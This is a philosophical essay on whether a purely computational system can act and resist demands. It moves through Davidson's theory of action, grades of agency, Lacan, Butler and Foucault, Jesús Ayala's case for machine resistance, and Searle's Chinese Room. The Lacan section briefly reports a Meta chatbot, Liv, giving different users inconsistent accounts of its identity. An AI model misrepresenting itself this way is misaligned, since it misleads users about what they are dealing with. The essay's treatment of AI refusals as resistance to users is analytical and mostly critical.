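# Can a Purely Computational System Act and Resist, or Only Cause Things to Happen?

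## Acting, causing and resisting

An agent, in the usual philosophical sense, is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers treat acting as narrower than causing things to happen. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, a fire is active when it burns a log, but a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense that the fire does not, and a person protesting an injustice does something different from both. Philosophers disagree about where computers fit among these cases. Some hold that a subject that is only a pattern of symbols or computations can cause things to happen but cannot act, and so cannot resist what anyone demands of it. Others think that acting depends on how a system works, whatever it is made of, and that a computer could in principle work in the right way.

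Suppose that someone gives the order to open a door, and the door stays shut. Here are four possible explanations:

- (a) The door has jammed in its frame.
- (b) The lock rejects the code.
- (c) A computer program weighs the order against a rule and keeps the door shut.
- (d) A guard thinks the order unlawful and leaves the door locked.

All four prevent the order from being carried out, and the person outside may be unable to tell them apart. In the engineer's sense, even the jammed frame resists, since it takes a crowbar to shift it. The dispute concerns a narrower sense, in which to resist is to oppose a demand or force because of something one wants, values or believes. Anything else that stands in the way merely impedes. The jam impedes, and the guard resists if anyone does. The program is the hard case, and saying that it "weighs" considerations already prejudges the answer a little,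 because weighing considerations is something people do.

### The standard theory of action

A woman who raises her arm to reach a book is acting. If someone else lifts her wrist, or a muscle goes into spasm, her arm also rises, but she has not acted. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science introduces action with this contrast. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the arm's going up from the raising of the arm.

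Most philosophers now start from an answer that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. She and Davidson both noticed that one event can be described in several ways. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. He did not alert the burglar intentionally, but it is still something he did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". An event is therefore an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Similarly, the guard who keeps the door shut may also be leaving a courier out in the rain, which is something he does even if he doesn't intend it.

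Davidson added that an agent's primary reason for an action causes it. This reason consists of a desire for some end, or another favourable attitude towards it, and a belief that the action will serve that end. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but only the wish for a haircut explains it. Davidson argued that the difference can only be that this wish caused Larry to go. On the resulting standard theory, behaviour is an intentional action when mental states that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view cause it in the right way.

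The last four words matter a great deal, as an example from Davidson himself shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused exactly the movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally, and arguably he did not act at all. A guard so outraged by an unlawful order that he faints with the key in his pocket would be in the same position. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. A common repair is to require that the agent's states go on guiding the behaviour, so that it would change if circumstances did. The climber does not meet this requirement, because his fingers would have slipped even if he had suddenly noticed a safety latch on the rope. No version of the repair has won general agreement. The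 problem matters for machines too, since it means that the right internal states and the right behaviour are not enough for action.

The standard theory has critics. Michael Bratman persuaded many that intentions play a role that desires and beliefs cannot, since a person may want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would clean them for years without going. Others deny that explaining an action by its purpose means citing a cause, and Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that Davidson's answer has made the place of the agent's own reasons harder to understand. But the standard theory remains the usual starting point, and both sides of the dispute about computers can use one feature of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the theory makes the capacity to act a matter of having the right functional organisation, that is, states that would cause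 the right events in the right way, a definition that does not mention biological material.

The guard also raises a difficulty because he does nothing to the door, and people often refuse by doing nothing. A lecturer who oversleeps and misses her class omits to teach unintentionally, but if she stays away to protest against salary cuts, her omission is intentional and she shows her agency as plainly as a colleague who writes to the newspaper. If actions are events with a certain kind of cause, omissions are hard to explain, because they seem to be absences of events. Randolph Clarke answers that an intention can explain why something did not happen much as it explains why something did. Maria Alvarez instead describes the power to act as a two-way power, to do a thing or not to do it. On either view, a door that stays shut can manifest somebody's agency, so the fact that the program's door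 doesn't move is no argument against the program being an agent.

### Grades of agency

The standard theory describes a fairly sophisticated creature. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, complains that philosophers who begin with human intentional action struggle to give any positive account of simpler forms, and it is better to recognize several grades of agency from the start.

Minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour. Jon Bowen, in a piece for Newman, Birhane and colleagues' *AI & Agency* (2019), gives the simplest test for it. A dropped object stops when it hits the ground, whereas a person who wants to go further down fetches a shovel, and then perhaps a drill. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, describes an agent as a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms in an environment, unlike the sun, which only metaphorically does something when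 it "rises". Under its three conditions, the system must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the active source of what it does, and regulate its activity by some norm. The paper reads these conditions strictly, so the system itself, rather than an observer or designer, must draw the boundary between it and the world. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) reads the same conditions loosely and finds that every AI system meets them, because each has its own hardware or software, spends resources on its interactions and runs towards a programmed goal. The two readings differ almost entirely over whether a goal supplied by a programmer counts.

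Minimal agency also has no sharp lower boundary. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch scores close to zero. A sponge larva swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, and a robot vacuum cleaner learns the map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some claim to agency, though a grain of sand in a current may follow a path similar to the larva's and has no such claim.

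Intentional agency, as in Davidson's account, is acting on beliefs and desires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act toward goals on the basis of such states. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, while others ascribe beliefs to an animal whenever doing so best explains its behavior.

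Full agency is the capacity to act for one's own reasons, with some control over whether one acts. It adds two things to acting on beliefs and desires, and an agent can have one without the other. The first is a relation to one's reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Someone who breaks into a run as the last bus leaves has a purpose and good reasons for running, but he may not know whether he hoped to reach the bus or to catch the driver's eye. Harry Frankfurt went further and argued that persons are special because they care which of their desires move them. An addict, for example, may want the drug and want not to want it. David Velleman concluded from such cases that the standard theory leaves the agent out altogether. The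 second addition is control. List requires that the agent have alternatives and that its own intentional states make the difference to what it does, which is how a court distinguishes a premeditated crime from harm caused by a sleepwalker.

Two further questions, about moral agency and consciousness, often get mixed up with these. A moral agent is someone who can answer for what she does. A dog acts on what it wants and sees, but few people would hold it to account. Companies make contracts and appear in court, but whether they are moral agents is disputed. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency for this reason and sets the threshold for moral agency particularly high. Consciousness is also distinct from agency. Practised drivers change gear without attending to it, and defenders of the standard theory do not require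 an agent to deliberate consciously about its reasons. A being might also feel a great deal without controlling anything. Manuel Velasquez, whose view Fourie reports, did not accept this separation, because he held that beliefs and purposes literally exist only in conscious minds. If he is right, settling whether a system is conscious will also settle whether it is an agent, but showing this takes an argument beyond the definitions.

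### What resistance requires

Applied to the guard, these distinctions suggest that resisting takes four things:

1. a demand, whether someone speaks it or enforces it with a shove;
2. some grasp of it as a demand;
3. an alternative to complying;
4. a ground for opposing it that belongs to the resister.

A guard who stays where he is because he is deaf to the order has not defied anyone, since he does not grasp that he has been given one. This grasp can be simple, and a mule that digs in its heels against a rope perhaps has some of it. Butterfill's distinction suggests that a resister with a fuller grasp would take the order as a reason offered to him and find it inadequate. A guard chained to the door is not resisting either, because he has no alternative to staying. Michel Foucault built a similar condition of freedom into his account of power, and whether a deterministic machine can ever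 meet it depends on what "could have done otherwise" means. The ground for refusing also matters. If a guard refuses every order before noon because his captain told him to, the opposition seems to be the captain's, unless the guard himself cares about obeying the captain.

Martin Luther's refusal to recant has all four, including the alternative he supposedly denied having. Asked to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Church, he reaffirmed it and, according to legend, said that he could do no other. Daniel Dennett took this literally and concluded that a free act needs no alternative. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List's reading seems better for resistance because it explains why we admire the refusal. If Luther had been physically unable to say the words of a recantation, he would have been closer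 to the jammed door.

The jam fails the second requirement. The lock seems to fail it too, since it responds to wrong digits but hardly to an order. The program in (c) does receive a demand, but everything else about it is debatable. It has a rule that blocks the order, but somebody wrote that rule, and Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of present AI systems from outside.

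### Programs, meanings and functions

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions for getting from an input to a result, in which no step calls for judgement. A computational system is one whose behaviour follows from rules for passing from one formally described state to the next. A very small program for the door could have three states and a single rule, that the door opens only if an authorisation comes directly after an order:

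| Present state | Order arrives | Authorisation arrives | Nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 (shut, idle) | S1 | S0 | S0 |
| S1 (shut, order pending) | S1 | S2 | S0 |
| S2 (open) | S2 | S2 | S0 |

Starting in S0, an order followed by an authorisation takes the system to S1 and then to S2, and the door opens. An order followed by nothing takes it to S1 and back to S0, and the door stays shut. The words in brackets are there to help the reader. The transitions would be the same if those words were removed or replaced with the names of chess openings, or if the system were built from relays or water valves. A combination lock also has a table of this sort, so computation as such does not distinguish the program from the lock. If (c) differs from (b) in any way that matters, the difference must lie in what its states do or mean.

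A large neural network is still a computational system by this definition, even though nobody could write out its table and training, rather than a programmer, determines most of what the table would contain. List classes neural networks as subsymbolic AI, whose architecture has no built-in interpretation, in contrast to symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit representations using logic.

The meaning of the states is a matter of intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief may be about the weather. The term does not refer to doing something on purpose. Longin distinguishes intentionality that arises from a system itself from intentionality that comes from outside it, and gives maps as an example of the second kind. A map of Paris is about Paris because people draw and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A traveller's belief that the station lies to the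 north does not seem to need a reader to be about the station, and if so, its intentionality is original. The label "order pending" on S1 clearly has derived intentionality, because somebody typed it. The dispute is over whether a computational state could ever have original intentionality.

Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief, a desire or an intention because of what it does in the system, whatever the system is made of. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses Robert Stalnaker's functionalist definitions in asking whether artificial agents have beliefs. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. So the guard believes that the order is unlawful if he is in a state that, given his desire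 to uphold the law, disposes him to leave the door locked. Each definition depends on the other, and neither refers to neurons. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) extends the approach from belief to agency. He takes the essential property of agency to be the ability to model what would result from one's own possible actions.

The objection is that the program moves from state to state because of the form of those states, while their meaning and the program's goals come from the people who built it and interpret it. On this view, the program can keep a door shut but cannot refuse to open it, because it neither understands an order to open it nor has its own reason to oppose that order.

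The reply is that understanding an order, or having a reason against it, consists in having states that play a certain role, and that a computational state can play that role as well as a brain state can. If such states keep the door shut in the right way, the program has acted. It has also resisted if those states include an understanding of the order, an alternative to complying and a reason of its own for refusing.

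## Lacan and Foucault on whether a subject formed by a structure can resist it

The doubt about programs has an older version about people. In France in the 1950s and 1960s, several thinkers argued that language and custom make human beings the subjects they are, much as a table of rules defines a program. If they were right, the guard at the door may be no more able to resist than the software. His idea of an unlawful order, and his pride in refusing one, came from the same society as his orders.

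### Positions in a network of signs

Structuralism began in linguistics. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held that a sign gets its value only from its differences from other signs. "Guard" means what it does partly because English also has "prisoner", "soldier" and "porter". The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss treated kinship in the same way, so that "uncle" and "bride" name places that someone has to fill. According to *Jacques Lacan*, an entry in the online encyclopedia No Subject, the French psychoanalyst came to linguistics through Lévi-Strauss and reversed the usual view that speakers come first and use words to express what they already have in mind. Lacan thought that a child enters a network of language, law and kinship, which he called the symbolic order, and becomes somebody by taking up a place in it. Before the child is born, its parents have usually chosen a name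 and formed many hopes for it.

His best-known illustration is Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter". A queen has received a compromising letter when the king walks in. She leaves it lying in the open, and the king notices nothing, but a minister sees what is going on and takes the letter before her eyes, knowing that she cannot protest. The police then search the minister's rooms night after night without success. The detective Dupin finds the letter in plain view in a card rack and steals it back by the minister's own trick. Lacan pointed out that the two thefts have the same three places and that different people occupy them:

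| Place | First theft | Second theft |
|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | King | Police |
| Sees that others see nothing, and thinks the letter safe | Queen | Minister |
| Sees that the letter is there for the taking | Minister | Dupin |

The minister is the sharpest person in the first scene, but once he holds the letter, he takes the queen's position and becomes as careless as she was. His character has not changed, and the letter's contents play no part, since Poe never reveals them. The summary *The Seminars of Jacques Lacan* quotes Lacan as saying that as the letter moves round, each of the characters "becomes someone else".

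Lacan gave this reading in April 1955, during Seminar II, a year-long seminar that drew heavily on cybernetics, the new science of control and communication in machines and animals. *Lacan's War Games* (Bradley, 2019) describes how Lacan borrowed the cybernetic language of circuits, feedback and entropy to attack Ego Psychology, a school that put a self-governing ego at the centre of the mind. Lacan asked his audience to imagine that every living thing has vanished and that an automatic camera goes on filming a mountain reflected in a lake. He wanted them to accept this as a phenomenon of consciousness, although no ego takes part in it. Few philosophers of mind would agree, but Bradley notes that Lacan wanted to know whether human beings are as human as they suppose, and cared very little whether machines could match human consciousness. In a lecture that June, Lacan said that a human being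 does not master language but has been thrown into it and is "caught up in its gears".

### A law in a run of coin tosses

Lacan showed how such gears could arise from nothing with an example that needs only a coin. Toss a fair coin many times and write down the results. Then read the series three tosses at a time, moving along by one toss each time so that the groups overlap, and give each group a number:

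- 1 if all three tosses are the same (HHH or TTT);
- 3 if they alternate (HTH or THT);
- 2 for anything else (HHT, HTT, TTH or THH).

The thirteen tosses HHHTHTTHHHTTT, for instance, give 1 2 3 3 2 2 2 1 2 2 1.

A 3 can never come directly after a 1, even though each toss is independent of the others. A group numbered 1 ends with two tosses that are alike, and the next group begins with those same two tosses, but a group numbered 3 has to begin with two that differ. After HHH, the next group can only be HHH, which is another 1, or HHT, which is a 2.

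The series also seems to remember. To work out which numbers can come next, we need to know only whether the last two tosses were alike or different:

| Last two tosses | Next toss repeats the last one | Next toss differs from the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Alike | Write 1; the last two are still alike | Write 2; the last two now differ |
| Different | Write 2; the last two are now alike | Write 3; the last two still differ |

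Writing a 2 always moves us to the other row of the table, and writing a 1 or a 3 never does. In the top row we can write only a 1 or a 2, and in the bottom row only a 2 or a 3. A 1 leaves us in the top row, so an odd run of 2s after it can be followed only by a 3, and an even run only by a 1. This holds however long the run is, even though each coin toss is independent of the earlier ones and nobody laid down the rule.

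*Why/How Does Anything Have an Unconcious?* numbers pairs of tosses instead of triples and finds a similar rule. The essay explains that Lacan took such regularities as the model for a grammar of the unconscious, which shows itself in ordinary speech as slips and errors. The table above is also a computational system, with two states and a rule for passing between them, and none of its numbers means anything. Lacan drew the general conclusion that syntax exists before semantics, which *lacan fractal memory cellular automata*, a web page on the coin game, quotes from the seminar.

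The example establishes that a law can appear in a random series without a lawgiver, but it establishes less about constraint. If the numbers were independent, a 1 followed by a 3 would turn up about once in every sixteen places. It never does, solely because of the decision to let the groups overlap. The law applies to the numbers and places no limit on the coin, so the coin can neither keep the law nor break it. After three heads, it is exactly as likely to fall heads or tails as it was before.

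To extend his argument from coins to people, Lacan needs the further premise that people exist as subjects only within the code. A man can be a guard, give an order or refuse one only in terms that a language supplies. The premise is convincing for offices and marriages, but less so for hunger or a toothache.

Given this premise, the charge against the structuralist subject is that it cannot resist the structure that formed it. To resist a demand, a subject must draw on its wants, values or beliefs, all of which the structure has supplied. Whatever the subject does in opposition is therefore produced by the structure, and the guard's refusal is one more permitted move, like a 2 after a 1.

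This argument doesn't show that a structure controls the subjects it forms. A parliament may set up a constitutional court that later strikes down the parliament's own laws, even though all the court's powers came from the parliament. But this comparison assumes that judges make judgements of their own, and a structuralist may answer that some larger structure determines those judgements too. So anyone who holds that a structure forms a subject who can still resist it has to say what in the subject the structure doesn't determine.

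### What the structure lacks

Lacan's followers answer that the structure is incomplete and that the subject arises where it fails. Alenka Zupančič, a Slovenian philosopher, argues this in an essay on AI and the unconscious, where she contrasts Lacan with structuralists and post-structuralists who think the subject is an illusion that discourse creates. ChatGPT looks to her like an almost caricatured proof of their view, since it is a structure without a subject that gives the impression of one. Lacan agreed that the subject is an effect of language, but he thought it was an effect of something language lacks, which Zupančič calls a missing screw.

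In his May 2026 talk *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, Slavoj Žižek suggests what might be missing. Marx sorted societies by their modes of production and put those that did not fit under "Asiatic mode of production". This looks like the other headings, but Žižek thinks it only marks a gap in the list. Lacan held that a word that stands for a subject works in a similar way. The title "guard" represents a man among sergeants and prisoners, but he never quite coincides with it, just as a father, in Žižek's example, is never fully a father. Someone who tries to put the whole of himself into words will fail. Žižek adds that there was no finished self before the attempt, and that the subject comes into being through the failure.

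This suggests where resistance might begin, though it can sound like wordplay. When the officer tells the guard that he is a guard and that guards obey, the guard may wonder why the officer is telling him this, what the officer wants, and what he himself is to the officer. Lacan calls this question *Che vuoi?*, Italian for "What do you want?". According to Zupančič, we become subjects only when we suppose that another person has desires we cannot make out, and ask how we stand in relation to those desires. Psychoanalysts call this hysterisation. Zupančič regards it as a strength because it lets us find the point at which an authority does not know what it wants. A guard who has found that point no longer thinks the order settles what he is there for.

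Neither philosopher thinks that a language model does this. Zupančič allows that by feeding human discourse into these systems we may also have fed in its missing screw. She suspects that it shows in their hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements they produce. She cites a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model hallucinated on 33 per cent of questions about public figures, more than twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. But a gap of this sort is only "half of the subject". The other half requires someone outside the system whose wishes puzzle it, and she doubts that a chatbot wonders what its users want beyond what they type.

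Žižek reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He thinks the world outside an AI system exists for the system only as something not yet known, never as something that disturbs it and arouses its desire. He calls the result drive without desire. An AI agent can keep going, as a drive does, without wanting anything.

Other writers have used Lacan to reach the opposite conclusion. Black and Johanssen (2025), in *The Subject of AI*, report a 2023 argument by Liam Magee and colleagues that a chatbot "desires the Other's approval", because its training and its exchanges with users make the user's satisfaction what counts. A reader who commented under Žižek's talk appealed to Louis Althusser, the Marxist philosopher who held that ideology makes people into subjects by addressing them as such. The reader argued that every prompt addresses a model as "Claude" or "ChatGPT" and so gives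 its "I" a place in the symbolic order. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that a subject with nothing more than a place in that order cannot resist.

Black and Johanssen also describe an exchange to which Zupančič's test seems to apply. In December 2024 the journalist Karen Attiah questioned Liv, a Meta chatbot that presented itself as Black and queer, about its makers. It answered that the team was mostly white and male, and when she caught it giving another user a different account of its ancestry, it asked her, "Does that admission disgust you?" This has the form of the question that Zupančič finds missing, "What am I for you?" It doesn't show that anything in Liv wondered about the answer, since a model trained on human conversation will have been trained on many anxious questions. Her criterion therefore cannot rest on what a system types. Black and Johanssen themselves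 reject the idea that chatbots have desires, because chatbots have none of the things that form a human subject, such as the shock of entering the symbolic order as an infant, early relationships and repression.

A gap in a structure can leave something undecided without giving a subject agency. Suppose someone erases the entry in the previous section's door program for what to do when an authorisation arrives in state S1. When the authorisation comes, the machine will freeze or do whatever its circuits happen to do, and in neither case has it decided anything. The coin series has a gap at every step, since the rules allow either a 1 or a 2 after a 1. The next toss settles which it is, but nobody would call the toss a decision.

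Zupančič and Žižek can accept all this, because they say that the gap becomes a subject only when something relates to it. But a chatbot and its user write in the same incomplete language, so the incompleteness of language cannot explain why one of them is a subject and the other isn't. The difference has to lie in what the user brings to the conversation, which seems to include a stake in what other people want of her. A functionalist would describe this stake as a set of states with a certain role: she represents the other person as having wishes that she cannot see, she cares what they are, and what she does next depends on the answer. Zupančič would presumably reply that this leaves out the essential point, that the other person does not know what he wants either and that no further information would help. She may be right about human desire, but it doesn't follow that a computational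 system could not be in that position. She expresses doubt about this in her essay but doesn't argue for it.

### Repeating a norm differently

Judith Butler, an American philosopher, finds room for resistance in repetition over time rather than in a gap in the structure. In *Gender Trouble* (1990) and later books, Butler argued that a norm exists only as long as people keep acting it out. Socially, nobody is a woman or a man once and for all. People dress, walk and talk as one or the other every day, and the repetition makes the result look natural. But a structure that depends on repetition cannot guarantee that people will repeat its norms faithfully. For example, "queer" worked as an insult because people kept using it. The people it was aimed at began using it for themselves in a different tone, until it became a name for a movement and a field of study.

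The guard's role also lasts only while guards keep performing it, and a guard can perform it wrongly or far too well. Workers who "work to rule", for example, oppose their employer by following every regulation to the letter, which brings work to a standstill. This answers the charge better than the gap does, because the structure supplied every rule that the workers use against it.

Critics, including the philosopher Seyla Benhabib, asked who does the repeating. Butler denied that there is a doer behind the deeds, and without one it is hard to see why a changed repetition should count as anybody's act. Butler replied that norms constitute a subject without determining it, and that a subject's formation is what makes it able to act. This explains how change is possible, but not which changes are resistance. A monk who miscopies a manuscript repeats it differently, and so does a monk who alters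 a verse because he thinks it heretical. The two copies may be identical, but only the second monk's is an act of opposition, because he objected to the original.

Language models repeat human phrases on an enormous scale and rarely in quite the same way twice. Butler's account therefore implies that they could shift the norms of a language, and perhaps they already do. But a system could shift norms without opposing any of them, as the careless monk does.

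### Power over subjects and capacity over things

Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, seems at first to strengthen the charge. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), he described how schools, barracks and prisons not only forbid things but also train people to be pupils, soldiers and inmates. His most famous example is the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether anyone is watching them, and so learn to watch themselves. If power shapes people this thoroughly, one may fairly ask what they could use to resist it.

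The Lacanian theorist Joan Copjec pressed that question in *Read My Desire* (1994). She complains that Foucault and the historians who followed him reduce a society to its relations of power and knowledge, and so cannot read desire. On her account, desire starts from the sense that language has deprived us of something, not from an object that society offers us, so nothing society offers will quite satisfy it. This lasting dissatisfaction would give people a motive to resist any social arrangement. Historicists answer that this supposedly universal subject is itself the product of a particular time and place, such as Freud's Vienna. Copjec denies that her subject stands outside history, since the failure she describes occurs within each society's own language. She does at least say why somebody might resist, which the picture of the Panopticon does not explain.

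In his later work, Foucault answers the charge differently, by making freedom part of the definition of power. Ayala (2026), in *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, sets out the relevant passages. To exercise power is to conduct the conduct of others by structuring the field of actions open to them. Foucault concluded that power is exercised "only over free subjects", by which he meant individuals or groups who can behave in several ways. He called what we exercise over things capacity, the ability to modify, use, consume or destroy them. If one person were completely at another's disposal and became his thing, there would be no power relation between them. Foucault counted slavery, for example, as a power relation only when the slave could run away, and not while the slave was in chains.

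The officer who threatens the guard with dismissal therefore exercises power, while the engineer who uses a crowbar on the jammed door exercises capacity. The charge is mistaken under this definition. A structure that left the subject no way to oppose it would be exercising force rather than power, so power over a subject must always leave room for resistance.

The definition has two problems. Ayala reports that Éric Alliez and Maurizio Lazzarato object that it hides colonial rule and the domination of women, where the people under power may have very little freedom. Also, resistance requires room to resist, but having that room isn't a reason to resist, since a guard with ten ways of disobeying may not want to use any of them.

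Foucault said almost nothing about machines, but his distinction between capacity and power seems to imply that they cannot resist. Engineers and users have a capacity over software, as a carpenter has over a plank. If they do not exercise power over it, it cannot resist them.

### Ayala's case for resistance by machines

Jesús Ayala, a philosopher working in Peru and Chile, thinks that Foucault drew the line between power over people and capacity over things in the wrong place, and he uses Foucault's own methods to argue this. Foucault taught that every order of discourse works by exclusion, and that separations and oppositions exclude as effectively as bans do. His own opposition between people and things excludes everything non-human from politics. Ayala compares this with speciesism, which the philosopher Peter Singer defined as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species.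 Singer accepted the distinction between humans and other animals and objected only to using it to rank them. Ayala similarly argues that denying that there are power relations with non-humans is already a way of exercising power over them. He adds that Foucault once predicted that "man" might cease to be the centre of our thinking, but still kept him there.

Even if the line does serve human interests, it could still be in the right place. Quarry owners have an interest in believing that rocks do not suffer, and that belief is true. Singer's argument has force because he could point to animals' own interests before he accused anyone of bias. Ayala needs something comparable in machines, and he turns to Martin Heidegger to find it.

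In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger observed that we hardly notice a tool while we are using it. It comes to our attention when it fails us, and he distinguished three ways in which it can do so. Ayala finds an equivalent of each in generative AI:

| Heidegger's term | The tool | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuousness | Is there but does not work | A processing error or an overloaded server |
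| Obtrusiveness | Is missing when we need it | An outage or a lapsed subscription |
| Obstinacy | Gets in the way of what we are doing | Unwanted corrections, or a refusal to help with a request |

The argument may be using "resistance" in two senses. A hammer with a loose head resists its user in the way a heavy door does, which has nothing to do with defying a government. Ayala anticipates this objection and replies that Foucault gives no reason to separate questions of being from questions of politics, and that a thing's unavailability is only a necessary condition of its political resistance. But if it is only a necessary condition, Heidegger's cases show no more than the kind of resistance a door offers, and the argument depends on what Ayala adds to them.

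He adds a fourth form of unavailability, which he thinks is peculiar to generative AI and calls oblique generativity. A user asks for one thing and gets something relevant but different. The system has not broken down, and it is neither absent nor in the way. It has produced more than the user asked for, or something to one side of it, and Ayala traces this to the way in which such systems choose their words. At each step a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. It turns the scores into probabilities and then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the highest scores. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

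P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ / T) over all tokens *j*.

Suppose that the text so far is "The door is" and that only three words are in play:

| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shut | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| open | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| singing | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At a low temperature the model nearly always writes the expected word, and at a high one it often departs from it. Ayala argues that a generative system must operate between these extremes, because it would be a store of fixed replies if it always gave the expected answer and would produce noise if it never did. Obliqueness would then be part of the nature of such a system, and better engineering or more careful prompts would not remove it.

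That overstates the role of randomness. An operator can set a model to always pick the highest-scoring token. Its answer to a given prompt is then fixed in principle, but nobody has stored that answer anywhere, and it may still surprise the person who asked. A pocket calculator is just as predictable, and it doesn't store a list of answers either. So a model's output is unexpected largely because of what the model has learned, and only partly because of the random draw.

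According to Ayala, divergent output becomes resistance if and only if someone insists that the output match the request exactly, and so restricts what the system can generate to a purely instrumental purpose. The user then has to rewrite the prompt, or the programmer has to adjust the settings. An artist who asks for a portrait and is pleased to get something odd has made no such demand and so meets no resistance. Much of the restriction comes earlier, when companies train their models to give customers what they ask for. Ayala calls this kind of power "datapolitics", which steers conduct by calculating what someone or something is likely to do. He thinks it governs people as well as machines, and hopes the two might one day resist it together. Among other things, he recommends designing AI systems to respond more randomly.

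Ayala also considers the objection that random divergence cannot be political resistance because the machine intends nothing. He answers that Foucault defined power by its effects on what others can do, so resistance should not depend on an inner state either. On this view, anything that changes the dominant party's field of action and forces it to readjust counts as resistance. He argues that requiring conscious intention would bring back the sovereign subject that Foucault had removed from political theory. He calls the result a "functional analogy" and does not claim that the model has intentions or consciousness.

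By this definition, though, the jammed door resists, because it forces the engineer to fetch a crowbar, and so does a flooded river that forces an army to go round. Ayala would say that a model's output differs from a river or a die roll because its meaning bears on the request. But a reply can bear on a request without opposing it. A waiter who mishears an order for salad and brings soup has produced something relevant and unrequested, but he hasn't defied anybody. Unrequested output is opposition only if it occurs because its producer objects to the demand, and nothing in the random draw amounts to an objection.

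This requirement also does not reintroduce a sovereign subject, or even a conscious one. On the standard theory of action, a person can act for a reason without consciously deliberating about it, and her reasons may come entirely from her upbringing. Most human resistance probably falls between conscious, self-governing intention and mere effects. Foucault's free subjects, who have several ways of behaving open to them, seem to belong there too.

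Ayala's account also makes resistance depend too heavily on the person who meets it. He is right to take from Foucault the point that nobody can resist unless something is demanded of them. But once the officer has given the order, the guard's refusal is still a refusal even if the officer is secretly glad of it. In Ayala's account, the same output resists a strict user but not an easygoing one, even if the system that produced it is identical in both cases. He acknowledges that the mismatch exists only relative to the use someone wants to make of the system. The mismatch is therefore a fact about users and their demands, which is useful to anyone studying how companies shape these products but is not evidence that the system opposes anything.

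A refusal such as "I can't help you with that" looks much closer to opposition, because it declines the request itself. Ayala classifies it, along with automatic corrections, as Heidegger's obstinacy, and attributes it to restrictions that serve ethical or commercial purposes. If those purposes belong only to the company, so does the refusal.

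## Searle's case that a program has no meaning and no causal power of its own

A refusal belongs to a chatbot, and not only to the company that trained it, if something in the chatbot amounts to an objection. An objection has to be about the demand, but the American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to give a machine states that are about anything. He later argued that a program doesn't even cause what the machine does. If he was right on both points, the program in door (c) doesn't refuse to open the door, and strictly speaking it doesn't keep the door shut either.

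### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but when asked, the computer could print that he didn't, because the programmers had supplied general facts about restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that the computer literally understood the story.

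Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined running a computer program by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters by shape and handing others back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the rules a program. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger, or even that it is a story. A computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either.

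The same room could produce refusals. Suppose a slip arrives with "Open the door" written in Chinese, and the rules lead the man to send back the Chinese for "No, that order is unlawful". An officer outside who reads Chinese will think somebody has defied him. But the man doesn't know he has received an order, has no opinion about its lawfulness, and might have opened the door if asked in English.

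Searle's argument, with three steps added to take it from understanding to acting, runs as follows:

1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have contents, since beliefs and desires are about things.
3. Form by itself is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having beliefs and desires.
5. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires whose content makes the action reasonable.
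6. So running a program is not enough for acting for a reason.
7. Resisting a demand requires a reason for opposing it, so running a program is not enough for resisting.

Step 5 comes from the standard theory of action. The door program illustrates step 3. Its states could carry any labels, and a form that fits many meanings cannot determine any one of them.

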